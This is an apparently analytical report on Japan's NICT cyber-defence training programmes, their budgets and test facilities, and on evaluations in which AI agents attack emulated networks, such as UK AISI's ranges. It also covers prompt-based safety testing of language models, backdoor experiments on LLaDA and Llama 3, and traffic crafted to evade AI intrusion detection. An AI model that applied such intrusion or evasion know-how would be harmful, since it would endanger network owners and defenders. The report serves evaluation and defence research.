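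The percentages are somewhat misleading. They are correct only if the ministry divided both figures by everyone who had attended either course, about 7,150 people. Course B had 3,950 attendances in those three years, so at least 9 per cent of the people who took it must have repeated it. Repeaters were still a small minority, but the case for reusing course B's scenarios was weaker than the ministry made it look.

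NICT has reused scenarios more often since then. Its brochure lists 21 scenarios for the group courses from 2017 to 2024:

- Course A used one scenario in both 2017 and 2019, and another for three years running, from 2021 to 2023.
- Course B had two new scenarios every year until 2022, then one new and one old in both 2023 and 2024.

This fits the ministry's advice, although NICT has not given that as the reason. Reuse saves work but makes a returning trainee's performance harder to interpret. Someone who finds the infected PC faster the second time may have become better at reading logs, or may remember which PC it was.

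### The online trial of course B

The Finance Ministry also wanted more online training, because running the venues took 59 per cent of CYDER's spending in FY2019. Pre-CYDER avoids that cost but leaves out the teamwork. NICT has therefore been testing an online version of the full exercise.

In October and November 2025, NICT offered local authorities four full-day sessions, two for beginners and two at intermediate level (NICT, 2025). Each authority could send one person per level. In 2026 NICT kept only the intermediate level and split it into two parts. Trainees first spend half a day in an online group exercise, with a lecturer on a live video link and tutors who visit each team's video room. They then do individual exercises, including practical work, whenever they choose until 29 January 2027.

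NICT scheduled eight group sessions between 15 October and 18 November, with 28 places each, or 224 at most. It reserved one session for regions where it does not hold course B in person, such as Hokkaido, Shikoku and Okinawa. The trial is free and open only to local authorities.

NICT's trainee manual, *CYDER Bコース集合オンライン形式 受講者マニュアル* (2026), describes an online trial of Course B with a scenario based on the one used in person that year. NICT designed the trial to have the same effect as a day in the classroom, but warns of unstable connections, less support from tutors and possible interruptions. Some participants may fail the connection test because their office's security filters block the exercise servers. If the office won't change its settings, NICT suggests they consider taking the course from home.

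In the individual part, which is online, up to 224 people may each want their own environment at any hour over several months, whereas in a classroom four people share one network for a day and everyone starts together. NICT has not described how it provides the individual environments. If each person gets a fresh network on demand, the system has moved closer to what AI intrusion experiments need, because runs with AI agents also finish at different times.

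### Attendance since FY2015

CYDER grew about fifteenfold in two years. MIC's target for FY2016, the first year under NICT, was 1,500 people from 500 organisations. The programme seems to have reached the target for people, because NICT's *National Cyber Training Center* reports 3,009 trainees for FY2017, about twice the previous year's number. NICT had added the beginners' course and held sessions in all 47 prefectures.

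| Fiscal year | Group exercises | Online courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 200 | none |
| 2016 | about 1,500 | none |
| 2017 | 3,009 | none |
| 2018 | 2,666 | none |
| 2019 | 3,090 | none |
| 2023 | 3,742 | 1,963 |
| 2025 | over 8,200 together with Pre-CYDER | included in the total |

The figure for FY2025 is again much higher, but it isn't comparable with earlier figures because NICT added people who took Pre-CYDER to those who attended a group exercise. A trainee who spends two days investigating ransomware in course C counts the same as an employee who watches two hours of videos. NICT probably counted some people twice, because it advises beginners to take Pre-CYDER before course A.

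NICT still puts attendance at about 3,000 a year in the same overview. If that refers to the group exercises, as it did in earlier years, roughly 5,000 of the 8,200 took Pre-CYDER. The nearest comparable figure is the FY2023 total of 5,705 for group and online courses, which would mean CYDER grew by about 44 per cent in two years, probably mostly online. The comparison is imperfect because the FY2023 online courses included an older introductory course with practical work, and the FY2023 figures count only people who finished.

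According to Finance Ministry figures, local authorities supplied about 60 per cent of trainees each year from FY2017 to FY2019. The share from national bodies rose from 18 to 31 per cent, while the number from infrastructure companies fell from 593 to 320. Attendance grew by about a third on the beginners' course but fell by about a quarter on course B. The ministry did not explain these changes.

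For StarBED, the number of networks matters more than the number of people. NICT held 105 sessions in FY2019, with an average of 29 trainees, and 106 in FY2023, with an average of 35. Teams have at most four people, so the 3,742 trainees in FY2023 needed at least 936 team networks, or about nine per session. This is good evidence that NICT can repeatedly produce isolated copies of a network on fixed dates. NICT has not published how many copies had faults.

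### Municipalities that stay away

All 47 prefectural governments sent someone to CYDER between FY2017 and FY2019, but 844 municipalities, about 47 per cent, sent nobody. Small towns are probably overrepresented among them, because a small town may have only one IT employee, and a day of training leaves the office without one. NICT's brochure quotes one such employee who still attends every year and says that being better informed makes it easier to leave the contractor in charge.

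NICT reported to a MIC panel in *実践的サイバー防御演習「CYDER」2023年度結果と2024年度の実施予定について* that the number of municipalities without attendance fell by about 40 per cent in FY2023. About a quarter of those still without attendance had at least taken an online course. More than 90 per cent of national bodies sent people to a group exercise that year.

However, NICT withheld parts of the report, and the public version omits how many municipalities are still on the list and how long a municipality must have been absent to count. If one attendance in any past year is enough, a town can leave the list permanently by sending one person once. Japanese municipal employees often change posts every few years, so the town may soon have nobody in its IT department who has taken the exercise. A better measure would be the share of municipalities whose current IT staff have attended in, say, the last two years.

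### What surveys and tests can show

More than 90 per cent of CYDER trainees said in questionnaires that their skills had improved, according to the Finance Ministry's review. The ministry also found that nobody had checked afterwards whether trainees shared what they had learned or used it at work. It recommended that NICT check this and give trainees something to take back to their colleagues.

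Satisfaction with CYDER is high overall in questionnaires completed after the course. Trainees who leave the comment box empty tend to be moderately satisfied, so there is probably no large group of unhappy trainees who say nothing. These questionnaires can show that trainees found the course worthwhile, but people who have just investigated an attack with a tutor at hand cannot judge well how they would manage without one.

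Abe and Hanada (2025), in *2025年日本国際博覧会向けサイバー防御講習「CIDLE」*, report the same "over 90 per cent" for a different course, the group training that NICT based on CYDER and Cyber Colosseo for the organisers of Expo 2025 in Osaka. That training had carefully chosen instructors and several rehearsals, so it may well have been good. But if nearly everyone gives the same answer after different courses, the question doesn't help much in telling a good course from a mediocre one. The written comments were more informative. Some participants wanted material closer to the Expo association's real circumstances, and those who took the online part disagreed about whether it was too easy or too hard.

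Knowledge tests are better evidence than opinions. In FY2017 trainees took one before the course and another afterwards. NICT's published accounts describe the tests but don't include the scores. A rise in scores would most likely be due to the course, since little else happens in such a short time. It would not show how much people remember a year later, or whether they can apply what they learned in a real incident.

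NICT is still collecting records of what trainees do on the exercise machines. In the 2026 trial it asks for permission first, and people who refuse can take the course anyway. Its researchers have used the mouse and keyboard records to study how fluently people handle the tools. Such studies could show that a trainee searches logs faster, but mouse movements can't measure other skills that good incident response depends on, such as calling the right people and deciding when to disconnect a server.

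The FY2023 report includes comments from participants, which are the closest thing to evidence from real attacks. According to NICT, some said that knowledge from CYDER had helped them in an actual incident, and others had reviewed their arrangements with contractors, network layout or security rules. These comments make it plausible that the training has practical effects. They don't show how common those effects are or what would have happened without CYDER, and NICT has an interest in passing on favourable comments.

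Nobody appears to have published a study of whether organisations that attend CYDER respond better to real attacks than those that don't. A simple comparison would be hard to trust because municipalities that send staff to CYDER probably already take security more seriously, and may have more money for it. Trained staff may also notice attacks that others miss, so their offices could report more incidents even if they suffer less damage. Serious attacks on any one town are rare, so researchers would need to follow many towns for years.

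An experiment would avoid most of these problems. When a session has too many applicants, NICT could draw lots for the places. Six months later, it could stage the same harmless test incident, unannounced, in the offices of applicants who did and didn't get a place. It could then measure how long each office takes to isolate the affected PC and report the incident.

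## Laws, goals and budgets that govern the facilities

CYDER is authorised by its own clause of the NICT Act, while StarBED mainly supports communications research, so they have different goals, funding and eligible users.

### What the law permits

Article 14 of the NICT Act sets out the institute's tasks, including cybersecurity in item 7. The first part of item 7 is the legal basis for the exercises, and the second lets NICT advise people whose internet-connected devices, such as routers and cameras, are poorly protected.

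Until March 2024, item 7 covered only the exercises. NICT's survey of devices with weak passwords was authorised by a temporary provision, which a 2023 amendment replaced with permanent ones. The survey needs explicit permission because NICT tries to log in to other people's devices. NICT owns the servers in Nomi, so an AI intrusion experiment there would not raise the same problem unless the agent got out of the testbed.

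Such an experiment would probably count as research, or as support for outside researchers, which is also one of NICT's tasks. It would not be an exercise under item 7, because it trains nobody. The government can also commission cybersecurity work from NICT under the Basic Act on Cybersecurity, and NICT's goals require it to carry out that work.

### Goals for exercises and for AI

MIC has published a comparison of NICT's goals for 2021 to 2026 with the draft goals for 2026 to 2031. The earlier goals included practical exercises for "national bodies, local authorities and others". The draft also names infrastructure operators, and requires the exercises to meet society's needs and have a high training effect. NICT will find it hard to demonstrate a high training effect, because most of its published evidence is attendance figures and satisfaction surveys.

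NICT has a separate goal for the software and networks behind the exercises. In the previous period, it had to build a platform to help companies and others train their own people. Now it has to open its exercise platform to industry, universities and government, taking into account each industry's needs and the demand for more advanced skills.

The new goals also have a heading that the old ones lacked, "AI × cybersecurity". It has two parts:

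- **AI for Security** means using AI to give defenders useful information in real time.
- **Security for AI** means testing how well AI models, and systems that contain them, withstand attacks.

The AI is not the attacker in either part. NICT could probably justify an AI intrusion experiment as research on new kinds of attack, but the ministries have not asked for one. They have also told NICT to develop a platform for evaluating language models, under a different heading on communication between people and AI.

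The ministries settled these goals in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed the Japanese government that spring. The ministries could still revise the goals. The final version of the goals that took effect in April 2021 cites a 2022 policy report and a 2023 law, so the ministries must have changed those goals after they took effect.

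### Goals for testbeds

The ministries want NICT to build a testbed where companies can try out Beyond 5G systems, from the network to the services that run on it. They want NICT to connect its equipment with that of universities and companies rather than supply and operate everything alone.

NICT must find out what outside users want from its existing facilities and adjust what it offers. It must also consider charging for their use and, if the benefits don't justify the costs, consolidating the facilities or concentrating on the most important ones. The ministries have not decided that StarBED's users will pay or that any part of it will close, but they want NICT to raise more income of its own, which makes charges more likely.

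Nagano, of NICT's testbed centre, presented the resulting plan in early 2026. Its centrepiece is the "B5G Innovation Testbed", with four main functions:

- **AI support** for developing and testing technology that uses AI.
- **Large, precise imitation networks** for technology that does not exist yet or costs too much to install.
- **Combined communication and computing**, in which the network itself processes data.
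- **Open connections** to new technology from inside and outside NICT.

Nagano's examples include disaster simulations, emulated smart homes, communication between vehicles and secure communication, but not break-ins or incident response. The diagram of the new testbed includes CyReal, the mixed environment that runs on StarBED. The government wants trials of AI and all-optical networks from 2028 and full use of the new infrastructure from about 2030, so the testbed centre has deadlines unrelated to security exercises.

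The cybersecurity goals point towards more demanding exercises on a platform that more organisations can use, and the testbed goals towards next-generation communications, with a review of each facility's cost and the demand for it. StarBED could serve both, because emulating a large network takes many servers, whether the network is for a city's smart homes or a ministry's offices. The ministries also rate both sets of goals as "high" importance.

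MIC assesses the exercises as part of NICT's cybersecurity work, but it assesses testbed research and the provision of testbeds under two other units. The testbed centre may therefore get little credit for months of server time used for security experiments. A formal joint project between the centre and the cybersecurity side would reduce this problem.

### Who may use StarBED

A leaflet that NICT issued in July 2019 gives the clearest published rules on eligibility. StarBED was then open to any researcher in industry, a university or government, provided the purpose was research and development. Users could either sign a joint or commissioned research contract with NICT, or join HIRP, a council that promotes cooperation in ICT research, and sign a memorandum.

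An AI company testing its own agents would probably have qualified, since this is research, but a consultancy seeking servers for a paid training course might not have. The leaflet has no separate rule for foreign organisations, though a joint research contract seems the more natural route for them. NICT may have changed the terms since the leaflet was published, especially since it replaced all the servers in 2023.

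On 27 January 2026 NICT signed an agreement with the Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funds basic research in information and communications through its CRONOS programme. According to Nagano, NICT will simplify and speed up testbed applications from CRONOS researchers and give them priority when it allocates resources. Other users may have to wait longer if the testbeds are busy.

Nagano counted 208 uses of NICT's general testbeds by 105 organisations from FY2021 to FY2025, including 23 research projects that NICT had commissioned. That is about 42 uses a year across all the testbeds, so the number for StarBED alone must be lower. The count is a poor guide to spare capacity, because one use might be a two-day test on five servers or a year-long project on a hundred.

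In its FY2025 business report, NICT describes continued work on TENTOU, StarBED's support software, including preparations for AI to control the infrastructure automatically. Such control could eventually make it easier to build and reset many networks, but NICT reports no tests of it.

### CYNEX and its open exercise platform

Outside organisations can also get at NICT's exercise networks without applying for StarBED. CYNEX, short for Cybersecurity Nexus, is the unit through which NICT shares its security data, tools and knowledge with companies, universities and public bodies. Its alliance had grown to 108 organisations by March 2026. They take part in one or more of four projects:

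| Project | What members do |
|---|---|
| Co-Nexus A | Analyse attacks together, partly with STARDUST |
| Co-Nexus S | Train security analysts and share information about threats |
| Co-Nexus E | Test Japanese security products and advise their developers |
| Co-Nexus C | Train their own students or customers on CYROP |

A college can use CYROP, NICT's lending service for exercise networks, to run a course without building a network or writing a scenario. NICT already offered the service in 2024, so the new goal of opening the exercise platform continues existing work.

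CYROP is attractive for AI intrusion experiments because it gives people outside NICT access to ready-made networks, some of which contain weaknesses for penetration testing. But NICT offers it for training people. A member who wanted to run AI agents on it would need to ask NICT, because an agent can send commands around the clock and much faster than a class of students.

Co-Nexus E may be the closer match in purpose. Testing a defensive product requires realistic attacks, and an AI agent could carry them out repeatedly under the same conditions. NICT has not announced a plan to use AI agents this way.

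An AI intrusion experiment might therefore involve the testbed, the training centres, CYNEX and NICT's research centre for AI security. All four would need to agree on who pays, who supplies the staff and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

### The budget and the planned large environment

Japanese ministries normally request money in the summer for the fiscal year that starts the following April. The cabinet approves a draft budget in December, and parliament then votes on it. A supplementary budget can add money during the year. Requests and draft budgets don't show how much NICT later spent.

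For FY2026, MIC requested 1.75 billion yen for NICT to train security staff. The money would fund CYDER and SecHack365, a year-long programme in which young people develop security technology. MIC also wanted "a large environment" for more advanced exercises, which it described as realistic and intended for people who have to deal with sophisticated attacks. It did not say how many machines the environment would have, where it would be or when it would open.

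The draft budget of December 2025 included 1.55 billion yen for this training work at NICT, 0.2 billion less than requested. The description of the work still covered CYDER and SecHack365 but no longer mentioned the large environment. The draft also listed 1.49 billion yen for the same work from the FY2025 supplementary budget.

| Fiscal year and stage | Training at NICT |
|---|---|
| FY2024 budget | ¥1.74 billion |
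| FY2025 budget | ¥1.25 billion |
| FY2025 supplementary budget | ¥1.49 billion |
| FY2026 request | ¥1.75 billion |
| FY2026 draft budget | ¥1.55 billion |

The FY2024 figure comes from MIC's earlier budget papers and covers only the training centre. The FY2025 figure for the centre alone was 1.20 billion yen.

MIC most likely moved the missing environment to the supplementary budget, which ministries often use for one-off construction and equipment. The supplementary amount of 1.49 billion yen is consistent with this, since it is more than a whole year's ordinary training budget. But MIC may instead have dropped the environment or reduced it to something too small to mention. The draft does not break down the supplementary money, so either is possible.

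There is no public sign yet that NICT has built the new large exercise environment. The main results in NICT's FY2025 report do not include it, though the president mentions improvements to shared equipment. This is only weak evidence that it has not been built, because the report ends in March 2026 and the request was for the year that began in April. The "CYDERANGE2nd" label on the 2026 online trial could refer to a first part of the environment or to a routine update of the older software.

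The location of the permanent environment is also unknown. StarBED would be an obvious choice because it has the servers and CYDER has used it for years, but a permanent environment there would take servers away from other users just as the testbed centre is preparing for Beyond 5G. NICT has more than a billion yen to spend, so it could buy separate machines and put them anywhere.

The "new" label on the FY2026 training money in MIC's papers is misleading. It evidently refers to a renamed budget item, since CYDER began in 2013 and the papers give a figure for the previous year. The draft amount is 24 per cent higher than in FY2025 but still lower than in FY2024, unless supplementary money is included.

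The larger budget may partly explain why NICT cut CYDER's fees for local authorities in FY2026, though neither MIC nor NICT has said the two are connected.

NICT reported that in FY2025 it held more than 100 group exercises and trained over 9,500 people, including those who took the online Pre-CYDER course. The figure in NICT's own overview is lower, at 8,200, perhaps because the overview did not cover the whole year. Another 40 people took part in SecHack365. NICT did not report what each part cost.

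MIC requested 2.07 billion yen for a second item that matters for CYNEX, collecting and sharing information about threats, and the draft budget granted all of it. The work includes placing NICT's own sensors on government computers and sharing its knowledge with private companies. The supplementary budget provided a further 2.85 billion yen for a research base. The government is thus allocating more money to observing attacks than to training people to respond to them.

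The draft does not list StarBED separately among its main items. StarBED's running costs probably come out of NICT's general funding, so outsiders cannot see whether they are rising or falling, or estimate what NICT would have to charge to cover them.

### The government's response to AI-enabled attacks

In May 2026 the Japanese government adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package of measures responding to Claude Mythos Preview and other advanced models (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). The National Cybersecurity Office announced it on 18 May, according to *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年 6月号* (2026), an AI security news digest from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA).

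The Health Ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* summarises the package on one page. Measures to find and repair software flaws include working with foreign governments and large technology companies, developing new technology, and using powerful AI for defence. Others concern infrastructure operators and government offices, with warnings, support for training and a first round of work in the financial sector.

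NICT could contribute to several of these. The training support probably includes CYDER, which already serves most of the organisations concerned, and NICT's researchers work on the kind of technology the government wants to develop. But the only provider of help named in the summary is Japan's AI Safety Institute, which is to give technical support. The summary contains no budget and no plan for a test facility.

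The government followed this with a $63 million package in November. *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a team that will use AI to test systems for vulnerabilities, along with better threat information and faster incident response. At 150 yen to the dollar, the package would be worth about six times the FY2026 draft budget for training at NICT.

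The new team could give NICT's facilities a more direct role than YATA-Shield did. People who use AI to look for weaknesses need somewhere to test it before they use it on a working government system, and an isolated copy of that system on StarBED would be suitable. It is still unclear whether the team will use NICT's machines or whether NICT will receive any of the money.

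## Experiments with AI agents, and Japan's own tests of AI

The most useful published evidence on AI intrusion experiments comes from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that builds networks, lets AI agents attack them and reports how far they get. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent had got all the way through one of these networks for the first time. By December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every run that finished.

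NICT tests AI too, and the Japanese government may soon spend far more on such tests. But NICT's main projects examine how models answer questions or how people can attack AI systems, not whether an AI can break into a network.

### From puzzles to networks

UK AISI used to test AI models on puzzles adapted from public hacking competitions, in which a player typically exploits one flaw to uncover a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on to its own cyber ranges because the puzzles were unrealistic, too simple and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. A model that solves them may still be unable to attack a company, where it has to find out which machines exist, keep track of what it has learned over many hours and recover from dead ends.

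The UK AI Security Institute describes its ranges as networks of machines, services and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain of attack steps. The agent starts where an intruder has just gained access. By the definitions used for StarBED, these networks are emulated because the agents attack real software, though the institute calls them "simulated".

Ghanem's plans included defensive tools, but more than a year later the institute said its ranges still lacked them, along with active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts. An agent could therefore set off alerts without consequence.

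SpecterOps, a security company, designed and built the ranges for UK AISI's study of multi-step attacks. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios and hosting for as many simultaneous copies as AI tests need. SpecterOps therefore already sells something close to what NICT might offer with StarBED and its exercise software.

### The first complete attack

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The network imitates that of a small, weakly defended company, and the full attack takes 32 steps. Human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

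*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The observed success rate doubled, but ten runs per checkpoint are too few to establish that the newer one was better at this range, because each rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

Progress was clearer on Cooling Tower, a second range that includes an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute had warned that the earlier failure showed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

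Results in these tests depend heavily on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model is allowed to read and write. UK AISI allowed 100 million on each range in April. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more. A result of 3 in 10 therefore applies to the model with that limit.

UK AISI also charts how far along the attack chain a model gets as it uses more tokens, which makes failed runs informative. An agent that reaches step 25 of 32 is evidently more capable than one that stops at step 5, although neither reaches the goal.

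### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range so far, imitates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

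The main difference from The Last Ones is that nobody deliberately built in a way through. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states in its abstract that the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a route on their own in a network that experts have tried to make secure. The institute expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time it was used.

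| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to reports that compare those five hours with the five months of construction, because passing a test is a different task from writing one. A fairer comparison would need human experts to attack the same network, which would give a benchmark like the 20 hours for The Last Ones.

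Both Astra models cost roughly ten dollars an hour to run. At the median prices, the 23 successful runs would have cost less than $7,000 in total. That is very little compared with the cost of five months of specialists' work, so the network was probably the expensive part of the experiment.

UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours each and the other half at least 5.3, for a total of at least 124 hours. Four days have only 96 hours, so the institute must have run at least two copies of the network at once.

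The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). But the result rules out luck as an explanation for the improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

That failure was hard to interpret on its own. When designers plant a route, they know that the goal is reachable, so a failed run is evidence about the model. UK AISI had no such assurance with Zero Energy, so if every model had failed, it could not have told whether the network was secure or the models were incapable. The Astra models got through, which showed that the goal was reachable. Even so, the institute noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

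An unplanted network also has no fixed list of steps, which probably makes partial progress harder to score than on The Last Ones.

#### The conditions of the test

The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on them for public use. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that its results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, so they can't show what an ordinary customer could do. Testing without safeguards was the right choice for measuring ability, because a model that refuses to start an attack gives no information about how well it could carry one out. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on cybersecurity help than the version the institute tested, and offers a more permissive version to a smaller group of approved users.

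A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than UK AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold, so the result is better evidence about moving through a network than about getting into one from the internet. The error alone doesn't explain the success, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same access and still failed. UK AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

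Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for an intrusion. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed, but the test doesn't show whether a real security team would have caught the agents. It also doesn't show whether the models could have kept their access or done real damage on a working network.

Thesis9 gives neither the number of machines nor a time limit, but describes the range as smaller than most corporate networks, with no cloud systems and no real users. A smaller network has fewer ways in but also less to search, so its size may have helped or hindered the models. The agents had no internet access throughout, so they could use only what was already on the network or what they made themselves.

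According to UK AISI, both Astra models carried out "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before. Ranges are harder to design for such agents because designers can no longer check the network against a list of known techniques.

UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its risk framework. One criterion for that level is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

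#### Faults in a carefully built range

Specialists had spent five months preparing the network, but two things still went wrong. Experts who reviewed the design missed the setup error, and an infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. UK AISI excluded that run rather than count it as a failure.

Losing one run in 24 is tolerable, and the researchers evidently noticed the loss. Alfons and CyRIS have no published failure rates for comparison.

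### Earlier automated attackers

Automated attackers are older than today's language models. In 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a contest in which computer systems attacked each other and repaired their own flaws while humans only watched. In *AIとセキュリティの交差点*, Takahashi contrasts this contest with the agency's AI Cyber Challenge of 2024 and 2025, in which systems based on language models found and fixed flaws but did not attack.

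Researchers at JAIST worked on automated penetration testing using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards when they succeed and gradually learns which actions lead to good outcomes.

Hu, Beuran and Tan described AutoPentest-DRL in 2020. Their software works out the possible attack paths from a description of a network and its known weaknesses. In the ten-machine office, one path might lead from the web server to a desktop PC and on to the file server. A neural network learns to pick the path that is easiest to exploit. In tests on thousands of generated examples, it picked the best path 86 per cent of the time and a valid one in the other cases.

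Those tests measured planning on a model of the network. The best path in the model may fail on a real machine, for instance because a service has crashed or a version number is wrong. AutoPentest-DRL could pass its plan to standard penetration-testing tools, but the 86 per cent refers to choosing paths, not breaking in successfully.

Nguyen, Hasegawa and colleagues at JAIST and KDDI Research later developed PenGym, which addressed this gap. They started from NASim, a simulator in which an agent learns by choosing actions such as scanning a machine or exploiting a service. NASim calculates the outcome of each action from a set of rules. PenGym instead performs the action on a virtual machine that CyRIS builds, and reports the real outcome to the agent in the same form. An agent can therefore train in either environment and then take the same test.

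In the largest scenario, agents trained in the original simulator often failed when they had to act on the emulated machines, while agents trained in PenGym reached the goal in every trial. The researchers traced part of the problem to errors in the simulator's logic and corrected them. After that the difference was small, with PenGym's agents needing on average 1.4 to 8 fewer steps to reach the goal.

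The experiment is good evidence that emulation exposes mistakes in a simulation, because an agent that has learned a false rule fails on a real machine. It is weaker evidence that agents must train on emulated networks, since training in the corrected simulator worked nearly as well. Researchers who need very many practice attempts may still prefer to simulate most of them to save time.

This research is now dated. PenGym's agents could only choose from a fixed list of actions, while the Astra models wrote their own commands and tools. The method of comparison is still useful, though. JAIST had already run CyRIS on StarBED, so networks like PenGym's should run there too.

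### The CREATE centre

NICT now researches AI and security mainly at the Center for Research on AI Security and Technology Evolution (CREATE), which it founded in February 2025. The centre has offices in central Tokyo and Washington, far from the servers in Nomi. Takahashi, its director, says NICT founded it because Japan increasingly relies on foreign AI models and needs people who can assess their risks, and because Japan also needs to be able to build its own AI for cybersecurity.

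CREATE's work and NICT's other main projects on AI safety mostly test AI as the target of an attack rather than as the attacker.

| Test | What attacks or questions | What it is aimed at | What the testers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's ranges | An AI agent | A company network | Whether the agent reaches its goal |
| PenGym | A reinforcement-learning agent | Virtual machines | Whether training carries over to real software |
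| CREATE's evaluation platform | Prepared prompts | A language model | How safely the model answers |
| Active evaluation platform | Automatically written prompts | A language model | Whether answers are harmful or false |
| AI Breach Challenge | Teams of people | An AI agent that handles email | How people can misuse the agent |

CREATE's AI Security Evaluation Platform sends sets of prompts to language models and scores the replies. The prompts follow attack scenarios, such as trying to get a model to ignore its safety rules or leak information. Takahashi lists ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini among the commercial models, and Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma among those with downloadable weights. The scoring criteria include safety, privacy, truthfulness and robustness (giving sound answers even when the input is distorted).

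The platform tests every model under the same conditions and displays the results side by side. NICT says this helps organisations choose a model. It showed the platform at the Interop Tokyo trade fair in June, according to クラウド Watch's *NICT、タチコマが育つ「WarpDrive」新機能やLLMの「AIセキュリティ評価基盤」などを展示* (2026).

Such a test needs access to the model and a good collection of prompts. It doesn't need an office network, and nobody has to rebuild anything between questions. Unlike an intrusion test, the platform examines a model's safeguards, which UK AISI had switched off. Whether a model refuses dangerous requests doesn't show how well it could break into a network once somebody removed its safeguards.

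#### Other research at CREATE

Some of the centre's other projects are closer to attack and defence on networks. In one, several AI agents read a program's source code and write the test harness for fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program unusual input to make it fail. Other agents check the harness. Writing these harnesses by hand takes expertise and time, so automation could uncover more flaws. Finding flaws is part of an intruder's work, but these agents examine one program at a time and don't have to move across a network.

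Another project studies intrusion detection systems that use AI to tell harmful traffic from normal traffic. Attackers can alter their traffic to deceive such a system, but careless changes often stop the attack from working. To find weak points in these systems, CREATE's researchers developed a way to produce test traffic that evades detection and still works. This could eventually help create realistic tests of whether defenders would notice an intruder, which UK AISI's ranges have mostly lacked.

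The centre has also compared how well two kinds of language model resist backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Most language models write one token after another, while diffusion models refine a whole passage over several steps. In preliminary results, the researchers found it harder to plant a backdoor in the diffusion model LLaDA than in Llama 3, and the backdoor affected LLaDA's accuracy less.

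NICT's English leaflet on the centre lists "AI-enabled cyberattacks and defence" among the research topics but describes no project on it. The centre's plans for the next few years concentrate on the evaluation platform, tools and data for the platform's users, and exchanges of researchers. Takahashi's plans do not include a range for AI attackers.

### A platform that writes its own questions

NICT is developing a second and much larger test of language models, the "active evaluation platform". On 14 October 2026 it announced a project with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer, and Sakura Internet, a cloud company, to put the platform into practical use. The 日本時事新聞 article *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) describes how the platform works.

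A developer can train a model on a fixed set of questions so that it scores well without being any safer. New kinds of misuse also appear faster than people can update the set. To avoid these problems, the partners' platform automatically writes new risky questions, puts them to the model and judges the answers.

Prototypes of two components are running:

- **WISDOM-AR** generates dangerous requests in large numbers and looks for abusive or criminal content in the replies. In one example, it asked for an email that would deceive people in the name of an invented authority. An openly available model supplied text that could have served an investment fraud, and WISDOM-AR flagged a risk of financial harm.
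- **WISDOM-CE** compares a model's statements with a large number of web pages and looks for contradictions. It caught a foreign model in an error about Momotarō, the folk-tale hero who sails to an island of ogres with a dog among his companions. The model had contradicted the dog's part in the voyage.

WISDOM-CE is only as reliable as the pages it uses, so it might well miss a mistake that many Japanese websites repeat. Sakura Internet plans to check whether the platform's judgements are valid, which is sensible when AI models are used to evaluate the output of other AI models.

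The platform also produces training data to correct the faults it finds. This is useful to developers, but a model trained on the data may learn to satisfy this particular judge, which is a milder form of the original problem. Regularly changing the questions should help. NICT is also not a fully independent examiner, because it does joint research with Preferred Networks, whose PLaMo models build on that work, and the company's future models are to become part of the platform.

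Sakura Internet hopes to start operating the platform in FY2027, on the infrastructure it uses to offer language models to business customers. MIC has requested about 46 billion yen for research and construction that year, roughly 30 times the amount in the FY2026 draft budget for NICT's training of security staff. The government will settle the figure at the end of 2026, and it may be much lower. Even so, the size of the request suggests that testing whether AI models give safe and truthful answers in Japanese is a high priority for the ministry.

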